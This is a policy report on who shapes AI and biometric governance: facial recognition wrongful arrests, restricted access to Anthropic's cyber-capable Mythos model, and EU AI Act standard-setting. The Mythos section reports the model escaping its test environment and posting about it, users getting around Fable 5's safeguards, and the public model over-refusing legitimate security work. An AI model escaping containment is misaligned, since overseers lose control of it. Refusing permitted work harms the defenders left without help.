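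### Wrongful arrests in the United States and the Detroit settlement

The first wrongful arrest to become widely known was in Detroit in January 2020, when police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his house in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. Someone had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and the Michigan State Police had used facial recognition to compare a still from the shop's camera with a database that included driving licence photographs. The search returned an old licence photograph of Williams. Detectives put it in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft picked him out.

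The line-up did not independently confirm the match. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the thief, so a witness who compared six faces with a memory of the video would naturally choose him too. Porcha Woodruff was misidentified in the same way. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after the victim picked her photograph from a line-up that followed a facial recognition search.

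In other cases, ordinary checks of alibis or appearance could have cleared the men before their arrests. Nijeer Parks spent 10 days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 for a crime that took place about 30 miles from where he was. Randal Reid spent almost a week in jail in Georgia in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 although he had visible arm tattoos that the suspect lacked.

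All five are Black. This fits NIST's findings, but it doesn't prove that unequal error rates caused the arrests, since Black Americans are also more likely to have a police photograph and to be investigated. A system with equal error rates would still produce more false suspects in a group whose members the police search for more often.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to a settlement. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules:

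- Police may not arrest anyone solely on the basis of a facial recognition result.
- They may not arrest anyone solely because a witness picked that person from a line-up that followed such a result, and they need independent evidence before they hold the line-up.
- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department audits all cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

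A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. The rules do not cover the threshold, so the software may produce as many false candidates as before. They aim to keep police from jailing those people, and the rule on line-ups addresses what went wrong for Williams and Woodruff. British guidance also tells investigators to find other evidence first, but no court supervises it, and the inspectorate found that officers did not always comply. A comparison with similar cities would be needed to show whether Detroit's rules have reduced wrongful arrests.

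The settlement also shows that a harmed person can get a say in the rules, but Williams got that say only after his arrest, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, and through a court that could bind the police.

### Who took part in the British decision

National poverty can't explain the unequal errors in the British case, since they occurred within one country. Unlike Facebook's failure in Ethiopia, this case involved a safety test, which the Home Office had commissioned. The test detected the problem, and police chiefs found a remedy that worked. The remedy was dropped because the forces that wanted more leads could object to it, while the people more likely to become false suspects could not, since they didn't know there was anything to object to.

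The published accounts of the decision describe an exchange between the NPCC and police forces, and mention no consultation with Black or Asian organisations. Amsterdam, by contrast, consulted affected people about its welfare fraud system. DESIblitz reported that critics of the British decision cited policing's own race action plan. Bodies that might have spoken for the public were also left out. In December 2025 the data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

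The affected groups might not have kept the higher threshold. Black and Asian people are also victims of crime, and some might accept a higher risk of a false match in return for more arrests. The inspectorate found that the public generally supports retrospective facial recognition, but the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* describes research which found that people support police use on condition that the technology is accurate and unbiased. Consultation might have produced a compromise, such as the lower setting for murders and rapes and the higher one for thefts. It would at least have forced the police to disclose the error rates and explain why they considered them acceptable.

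Parliament began to ask these questions only after publication. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights sent the Home Secretary a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology*, asking whether forces were still using the old software, which thresholds they were allowed to use, and how many wrongful arrests there had been. In November, HMICFRS announced 16 recommendations in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, including clear national standards and better training for investigators. The same month, the government promised a law and an independent body with the power to pause deployments. Police would also have to show evidence from independent tests that the technology does not discriminate, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

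The government also plans to replace the software with an algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the replacement with the same photographs. At thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no wrong candidates, so there was no difference between groups. At a looser threshold of 2,010, it returned a wrong person in 8.2% of searches for people in their twenties and 2.8% of searches for people over 41. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, it found 95.3% of the Black men who were in the database and 90.2% of the Black women.

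Better software therefore removes much of the conflict between finding suspects and protecting strangers, at least with good photographs, but someone still has to choose a threshold within the safe range. The Joint Committee asked whether the police would have to stay within that range. The new software was still on trial in November 2026, and the government plans to make it available to forces in 2027.

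## Restricted access to an AI model that finds security flaws: Claude Mythos in 2026

In 2026, AI developers began deciding which organisations could use a protective tool. The best-known case is Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic first gave it to a small group of mostly American organisations so that they could repair their systems before criminals had a similar tool.

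### Why the same model helps attackers and defenders

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider steal data or take control of a computer. Finding such a flaw requires reading the code closely and working out how it behaves in situations that its programmers didn't expect. Defenders and attackers both do this work, but defenders then write a corrected version for users to install, called a patch, while attackers write a program that takes advantage of the flaw, called an exploit. Defenders sometimes write exploits too, because a working one proves that a flaw is serious. A model that refused every request for an exploit would therefore hinder honest security work.

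Until recently, a shortage of skilled attackers protected many organisations. The World Bank writes that AI can cut the time needed to find an unknown flaw and write an exploit from days to as little as a few minutes. According to specialists in the Financial Access Initiative's *Financial inclusion's efficiency is now exposure*, a summary of a webinar about lenders that serve poor customers, attackers went after organisations with a lot to steal when each attack took skilled labour. Once an attacker can try thousands of targets at the same time, a village lender is worth attacking too.

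Attackers also have an advantage in timing. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it immediately, whereas defenders have to find the flaw, repair it and install the patch on every affected computer. If both sides received the model on the same day, attackers would often strike before the repairs were done. Giving defenders the model early offsets this advantage, as long as they can complete the repairs during the head start and nobody leaks the model.

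### Who got access to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme for using it in cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had tested five million times without finding the flaw.

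Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to the model, according to MyBroadband's *The threat every South African bank should be worried about* (2026).

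In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the additions included power, water, healthcare and communications providers. Many were suppliers whose software governments and companies around the world depend on.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that redirect some risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Glasswing members could upgrade to a less restricted successor, Mythos 5. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both off for every customer because it saw no other way to comply immediately. The company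 wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the finding minor. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models.

Mythos 5 was back in use by 21 August, when Anthropic opened it to business customers in a limited form. They could have the model scan their own code and suggest patches but could not instruct it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

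Since 6 October, many more people have been able to apply for direct access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. The lowest, for defensive work, is open to organisations and individuals such as independent researchers. Applicants need a paid plan, an identity or business check, and security controls such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission. The highest is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

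OpenAI uses a similar approach, and by June it was vetting security researchers and organisations for access to a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Anyone can download open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese company Z.ai, without needing approval.

### Who was left out at first

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, so none came from Europe, Britain or South Africa. Anthropic's announcement didn't name the 40 or so other organisations, but Bellan reports in *Anthropic expands AI-powered cybersecurity program Project Glasswing to 150 organizations* that European nations joined for the first time in June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries. None is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one that isn't rich. Britain is also missing, although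 its AI Security Institute had already tested the model. Because the list is incomplete, it doesn't show when British banks got access.

MyBroadband reported in May that Anthropic's programme had excluded most South African firms. Much of the article relies on Bijan Sanii, whose company sells fraud detection to South African banks and benefits when they worry, but the exclusion is not disputed. Standard Bank, South Africa's largest bank by assets, had announced a leak of private client information in April, and the payment processor Adumo had also suffered a breach. Nobody confirmed that the attackers used AI in either breach, so neither shows that access to Mythos would have helped.

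Small lenders were further from getting access. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* found it unclear whether the programme's protection would ever reach microfinance lenders, mobile-money operators and community banks, many of which can't afford equivalent defences. At the webinar, Andrée Simon of the microfinance group Finca International said that such lenders were "not even close" to affording basic modern technology. The webinar's moderator, Tim Ogden, had noticed the same pattern in the United States, where the size of the institutions, rather than national wealth, could explain it. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the twenty largest American banks to discuss the threat, and Ogden wondered when anyone would invite the community banks and credit unions.

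Anthropic favoured large organisations because it estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a company can support only 50 organisations, choosing those with the most users is a sensible way to reduce total harm, but it gives less weight to how badly each person would be harmed. A mobile-money operator with 10 million customers would fall far below the 100 million figure, even if an attack left all of them without money for food.

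Politics also affected the choice. Anthropic's April announcement says that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, which a large bank can do more easily than a rural lender. Axios also notes that selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release, so their interest in the arrangement is partly commercial. The June order from Washington removed access for both foreign and American customers, and it showed how little say foreign users had in decisions that could cut them off overnight.

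### Incident response teams in rich and poor countries

Organisations without Mythos can still defend themselves if someone tells them which flaws matter and helps when an attack succeeds, which is the job of computer security incident response teams. The World Bank says that high-income countries host more than 500 of these teams, whereas only six low-income countries have a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association.

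This comparison counts teams on one side and countries on the other, so a low-income country with three member teams counts once, and one whose team never joined FIRST doesn't count at all. In November 2026, shortly before the Bridgetown AI summit, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill described both figures as teams, 500 against six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The original wording supports the narrower claim that roughly three-quarters of the world's approximately 25 low-income countries have no team in FIRST.

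Some of the 500 teams may also protect a single company. SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports that the association has more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, including national teams and corporate teams at Google, Airbus, Samsung and Standard Bank. The figure for rich countries may therefore partly reflect where large companies have their headquarters. The World Bank's numbers come from its own work in 2024, so the count may have changed. A World Bank note from the same year explains how developing countries can set up such teams (de Salins and Collett, 2024).

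MEA Tech Watch reports that cybersecurity spending is also unequal, at about $1 per person in countries such as India and Mexico and $30 in the United States and Canada. But confidence in a country's defences doesn't simply rise with its wealth. In a survey by the World Economic Forum, 84% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa were confident that their country could protect its critical infrastructure, against 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. These answers don't measure how well countries can actually protect themselves, and the Latin American ones may partly reflect experience. In 2022 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, crippled more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica for nearly two months. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank book, puts the cost at 2.4% of the country's annual output.

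A shortage of response teams can also make it harder to get the strongest tools. Anthropic accepts full membership of FIRST as one proof that a security firm qualifies for the middle tier of access. Firms without it can offer other proof, such as a testing accreditation or credit for discovering a recent flaw, and small firms can use certified staff and a recent test report. The rule therefore doesn't bar a security firm in Malawi, but such a firm will probably need more paperwork than one in Munich.

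### Whether fixes to shared software protect everyone

Anthropic's main defence is that its partners maintain software that nearly everyone uses. Linux, for example, runs most of the world's servers. When a partner repairs a flaw in it, a hospital in Lagos can install the same free patch as a bank in New York, and neither needs access to Mythos. If this is right, unequal access to the model can still protect people equally, and giving it to 50 organisations with millions of users would do more for poor countries than giving it to 50 poor organisations.

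The argument is strong for software that updates itself, such as most web browsers. It doesn't cover software that only one lender or region uses, because no Glasswing partner has a reason to check it. FinDev Gateway writes that the July 2024 attack on a single technology provider in India disrupted payments at nearly 300 small, mostly rural institutions and left customers unable to withdraw cash, though nobody reported financial losses. Repairing flaws at a supplier like that would protect hundreds of lenders at once. Anthropic followed this logic when it added more suppliers in June, but it mainly added firms with a far larger reach.

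Patches also have to reach the computers that need them. In June Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. CyberScoop cites a report by three security groups which concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The number of flaws found, or even of patches written, doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

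A published patch can also help attackers, because it draws attention to the flaw. The research group Epoch AI found in an October 2026 report, listed in its *Open-weight models*, that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Anyone who installs updates late remains exposed for longer.

A head start can remove a smaller share of the exposure for users who are slow to install patches, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Mythos finds a flaw, that the software's maker publishes a patch two months after the head start begins, and that attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as they see the patch. A bank installs the patch after two weeks and a clinic after ten months, so the bank is exposed for half a month and the clinic for ten. Without the head start, suppose attackers find the flaw themselves after six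 months and the maker needs another month to publish a patch. If the bank and clinic install it as slowly as before, the bank is exposed for a month and a half and the clinic for eleven months. The head start therefore shortens each one's exposure by one month, which is two-thirds of the bank's exposure and one-eleventh of the clinic's.

Slow users therefore benefit from repairs to shared software, but the clinic in this example would gain far more from help with installing patches than from an earlier start on finding flaws. The World Bank notes that developing countries typically lack a strong community of cybersecurity experts, so many of their organisations are probably like the clinic. Anthropic's announcements do not report how quickly its partners' fixes reached users in different countries.

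The other defence of the restriction is that a wider release would have helped attackers. This fear was reasonable in April, because spies and criminals had already used weaker public versions of Claude in real attacks. The World Bank also reports that Mythos had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its escape online, which nobody had asked it to do. In early June the company said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

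However, Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, and the limited scans in August offered a way to share the benefits without handing over the model. A customer who receives only a list of suggested patches can do little harm with it. Anthropic might have offered such scans to small lenders earlier, but it would first have had to build the product and test its limits. A lender would also still need someone to review the patches.

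Broad safeguards also hinder defenders. A manager at Anthropic told Axios that Fable 5 would sometimes refuse legitimate security work because the company had chosen to be cautious at launch. This is another case of over-refusal, and it affects defenders who haven't passed the vetting.

### How long the head start lasted

The head start ends when attackers can use a model of similar ability without supervision. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have one within 6 to 12 months of June 2026. Some rivals were close much earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and observed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. Around the start of May, the American security firm Theori used its own AI system to find a severe flaw in Linux. But OpenAI controls who can use its models and can ban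 users, so open-weight models are the better guide to what criminals can get.

Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks. The best open-weight model it assessed was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If the same delay applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between early October and early November 2026. Organisations that got access to Mythos Preview later would therefore have a shorter head start.

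| Access began | Who gained it | Head start if open models needed 6–7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners and more than 40 others | 6–7 months |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | 4–5 months |
| 21 August | Claude Enterprise customers, for scans of their own code | 1½–2½ months |
| 6 October | Vetted organisations and individuals on paid plans | 1 month or less |

By October, Anthropic had opened the programme to nearly anyone who could prove they did security work, but a small lender that joined then would have received almost no head start on attackers. It would still benefit, since it could check its own systems with a model at least as good as theirs.

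The delay may have been longer or shorter than this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, measured a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI warned, however, that this result did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Its most realistic tests also lacked the active defenders an attacker would meet in a well-protected company. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

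Open-weight models lack the controls that selective access depends on, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

The same openness helps defenders whom the AI companies leave out. A lender can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending its code to an American company or depending on a US government decision. It is also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But attackers can download the model on the same day, so the lender gets no time to prepare.

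### Who is hit by AI-assisted attacks

The best-documented attacks that used AI hit large organisations. The World Bank reports that in 2025 a group of spies used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. That December, hackers used Claude against Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. In 2026 Amazon's researchers found that hackers had used common AI tools to breach 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. None of these cases involved Mythos. The people exposed in the Mexican case were mostly ordinary taxpayers, who had no say in how the government protected their records.

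African organisations appear to face more cyberattacks than the global average. TechCabal's *How AI is turning African businesses into easier cyber targets* (2026) cites a report by the computer company HP that counted an average of 3,153 attacks a week on each African organisation, about 60% above the global average, and about 4,700 in Nigeria. In the harm formula, this is higher exposure. The count includes attacks with and without AI, and the article appeared in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The figures therefore show that African organisations had reason to want early access, but can't show that lacking it harmed them.

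A successful attack also does more damage to a small business. TechCabal cites a study in which about 22% of small and medium-sized South African firms hit by ransomware eventually closed. Head Topics' *AI-Fuelled Cybercrime Hits Small Businesses as Attacks Grow More Sophisticated* reported in December 2026 that an electrical contractor in Canada with eight staff lost $36,070 to fraudsters who posed as a supplier by email. Charles Finlay, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, said that many small firms don't survive a serious attack because they lack the expertise and money to defend themselves.

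That fraud exploited trust between people, so a tool that scans code for flaws would not have stopped it. The account doesn't establish that the fraudsters used AI. Recent attacks had also hit Bell Canada, Staples Canada and the federal government, which have far more resources. The evidence from that autumn supports the claim that small victims recover less well, but it doesn't show that they are attacked more often than large ones, or that early access to Mythos protected anybody who had it.

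To test that, researchers would need to compare losses at organisations that joined Glasswing in April with losses at similar organisations that joined later or not at all. Many losses would be missing from the data. The World Bank's book estimates that more than 40% of cyber incidents go unreported, and the gaps are probably largest in countries with no response team to collect reports.

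## Who writes the technical standards for the EU's AI Act

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, but the detailed rules for high-risk AI in the European Union come from a committee that anyone can in principle join through their country's standards institute. The EU also pays organisations to represent consumers and workers there. The committee is therefore a good test of how much say in governance people gain from a formal right to take part.

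### How the law leaves the detail to standards

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, among other things. The Act describes these duties in general terms. Article 9, for example, requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable" but gives no threshold.

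Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from recognised organisations. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are Europe's national standards institutes. Their committee writes the text, and the Commission checks it against the law. If it passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the matching part of the law. Companies may comply in another way, but they must show for themselves that it is good enough. For most high-risk systems, the company carries out its own conformity check.

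Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, cites researchers who say the AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure the temperature at which a teddy bear burns, but not how many suitable applicants a recruitment program may wrongly reject before the risk becomes unacceptable. Whoever sets that number decides how applicants, employers and software companies share the harm and the cost, even if it appears among engineering parameters.

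The choice of a bias test is political in the same way. Suppose a recruitment program recommends 300 of 1,000 applicants from a large group (30%) and 24 of 100 from a small one (24%). The program would pass a test that requires the small group's rate to be at least four-fifths of the large group's, because 24 is exactly four-fifths of 30. It would fail a test that allows a gap of up to five percentage points. It would pass a third test that counts only gaps chance would rarely produce, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the program treated both groups alike. If the small group had 1,000 applicants and the rates were still 30% and 24%, chance would produce such a gap only about once in 400 times, and the program would fail. The third test therefore protects small minorities least, although its wording treats everyone the same.

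The committee has been drafting a standard on bias. According to *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 12* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for the committee, the standard's subject includes bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) specify as unwanted. The description also refers to the AI Act, which sets its own limits, but it gives the people the system assesses no part in deciding which bias is unwanted.

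### The committee and its votes

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for AI Act standards in May 2023 and a revised one in June 2025. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that the whole committee has more than 300 experts.

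JTC 21 has five working groups. The first coordinates the others, and the second handles risk management, quality management and conformity checks. The third deals with engineering questions, including datasets and bias. The fourth covers transparency, human oversight and effects on fundamental rights, and the fifth covers cybersecurity. The experts in these groups represent themselves or their employers, not their countries. They write a draft and work through comments on it before it goes to a committee ballot, a public enquiry and a formal vote.

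Only the national delegations vote. Each takes its position from a "mirror committee" run by its national institute. EU law also guarantees a place for small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers, represented respectively by Small Business Standards (SBS), ANEC, ECOS and ETUC. These organisations can attend, comment and lead groups, but cannot vote.

The public enquiry is open to more people. Any interested person in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment on a draft, including people who never joined a standards institute. People in other countries have no such right, even if their governments later copy the European rules.

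### What it costs to take part

An expert has to pay a membership fee to a national institute before joining its mirror committee. A multinational can easily afford the fee, and it can join several institutes if it has offices in several countries. Experts usually also pay for their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. Another non-profit participant needed nine months to get access to the documents. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), JTC 21 has issued a paper on managing the stress that heavy workloads cause its experts.

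Language adds to the cost, because the experts draft in English. The English draft of the risk management standard is dated May 2026. The German institute, DIN, published a German and English edition for comment on 11 September, with copies priced from 173.40 euros, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). National institutes may offer other ways to read drafts.

The EU partly funds the four recognised organisations. On average, it gives ANEC 1.37 million euros a year, ECOS 833,000 and ETUC 366,000 in operating grants, and SBS gets 1.65 million for specific projects. These sums cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The European Commission says the funding offsets most of the costs, but acknowledges that the organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills in standardisation. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence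 standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 9* (2025) reports that a private fund, the European AI & Society Fund, paid for an ANEC task force that trains nine consumer professionals from eight countries to join their national committees.

Money matters most for the unseen work of following and drafting the standards. An officer of one national committee estimated that about 20 of its members follow the work and that at most five write anything. When there is no draft yet, whoever brings a text has an advantage, and companies that already have an internal AI policy can submit it as the starting point. An expert with long experience described seeing people from seven countries make similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee agreed,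 so Microsoft doesn't gain three votes, but it does gain a strong voice in forming three positions.

### Counting who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee JTC 21, or whom others described as members, and adding a few from conference pages. The Commission disputes the resulting picture and cites a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. For national committees, the Observatory used the lists that three institutes publish. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the industry shares.

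| Committee and method | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, 143 people found online | 54 from companies (38%) and 24 from consultancies (17%) | 23, including think tanks (16%) | 13 (9%) |
| JTC 21, committee's questionnaire | No separate figure | No separate figure | Over half, together with academics, public authorities and "independents" |
| France, published list | 56% | 18% | 4% |
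| United Kingdom, published list of 89 | 50% | About 20% | 2 people (2%) |
| Netherlands, published list of 52 | 58% | No figure | No figure |

The Observatory gives no number for public officials. They would be among the 29 people, a fifth of the sample, who fall outside its categories.

Both accounts of JTC 21 could be true. If consultants described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, people from companies would also be a minority in the Observatory's own sample, at 54 of 143. The disagreement would then be about whom consultants represent, which neither count can settle because consultants don't have to name their clients. The Commission published no figures from the questionnaire, and it does not know the experts' employers, because CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national institute appointed each expert.

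The Observatory's sample has weaknesses too. It may overrepresent consultants, who have a reason to mention the committee online because they sell their expertise, though the Observatory argues that there is no reason to expect such a bias. The sample was also incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts at the time. If the total was 200, the sample missed 57 of them, and companies and consultancies held between 39% and 68% of the places, depending on who those 57 were. Civil society could have held up to 35%, but only if all 57 came from it. The national lists are more reliable because they don't depend on who uses LinkedIn, and they show the mirror committees that decide the votes.

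Small companies also complain. Based on interviews with 23 companies, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) report in *Making digital regulation work* that participation and influence in the committees are unbalanced. The three have ties to the AI industry and are unlikely to share the Observatory's general suspicion of business, so their agreement on this point carries some weight.

Disabled people are represented on the committee mainly by other groups. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, takes an active part, and its members deal with disability discrimination among other kinds. In December 2025 ANEC held a webinar on vulnerable consumers and the AI standards with Malcolm Fisk, a professor of ageing who represents ANEC in the coordinating group. ETUC's account of the Copenhagen plenary also names the children's rights group 5Rights, but no organisation run by disabled people and none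 that speaks for an Indigenous people. The Sámi live in Norway, Sweden and Finland, whose institutes belong to CEN. The account is not a full attendance list. Disabled and Indigenous people are among the groups that a poorly chosen bias test would miss.

### The dispute over the word "risk"

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 was over a definition. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and a Microsoft employee who had edited it was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, big technology companies and American interests pushed hard for Europe to adopt it.

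ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act risk means danger to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a bank finds that its lending program wrongly rejects applicants from one district, and that correcting it would cost 2 million euros. Under the organisational definition, the bank can compare that sum with the likely cost of complaints and keep the program unchanged if complaints would cost less. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them complains.

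The dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. The experts then agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and depart from it wherever the Act required. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, partly because of its concept of risk. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, and the public enquiry on it closed in January 2026. The Commission announced the publication of EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). ISO/IEC 42001 also went to a ballot as an ordinary European standard, but ETUC notes that it doesn't cover all of the Act's requirements on quality management.

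The organisational definition therefore did not become the standard route to compliance. It is hard to say how far civil society brought this about. SBS, one of the four recognised organisations, chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, and civil society members told the Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the groups, but neither the Observatory nor the Commission credits them with this change. The Commission's power to refuse a standard was probably decisive, since companies would have had little use for a text that it would not publish.

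In May 2025 the same group was working on a catalogue of risks, from which companies could have learned which harms to look for. By December it had set aside the contributions to it to finish the risk management standard faster, and planned to return to them in 2026. Luxembourg's standards authorities now list a "check list" of AI risks on the Portail Qualité as a technical report in preparation. If this is the same project, it will inform companies but not bind them, because technical reports contain no requirements. A company could then follow the risk management standard without considering a harm that consumer or equality groups had put on the list.

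### Late standards and late obligations

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025. That October they decided to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The decision also favoured people who could already afford to be active.

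EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The others were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updates. The German enquiry on the risk management standard closed on 11 November, so in December the experts still had comments to resolve before a formal vote.

Legislators responded to the missing standards by postponing the obligations. A law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for stand-alone systems, including those employers use for hiring and dismissal, now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

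The delay may affect some people beyond those dates because the high-risk rules are not retroactive. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that a recruitment system already on the market by then would not have to comply unless its maker changed it significantly. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply from the end of 2030. Applicants rejected by such a recruitment system would still have data protection and equality law, but they might never benefit from the AI Act's requirements on bias and oversight. Slow work on the standards can therefore leave people without those protections, as weak standards can.

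Some of the Observatory's sources suspected that large companies had delayed the European work to keep decisions at the global level. No document supports this suspicion. The Commission blames the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so it is too early to say whether a standard written with more civil society members would have prevented more harm.

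### The worldwide committee

The international counterpart of JTC 21 is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A national institute can register as a participating member, which votes, or as an observing member, which receives the documents and can comment. A country that does neither has no formal say. SC 42 gives African, Latin American, Caribbean and Pacific countries their main chance to take part, because JTC 21 gives votes only to European institutes and had only Japan and Canada as outside observers in Copenhagen.

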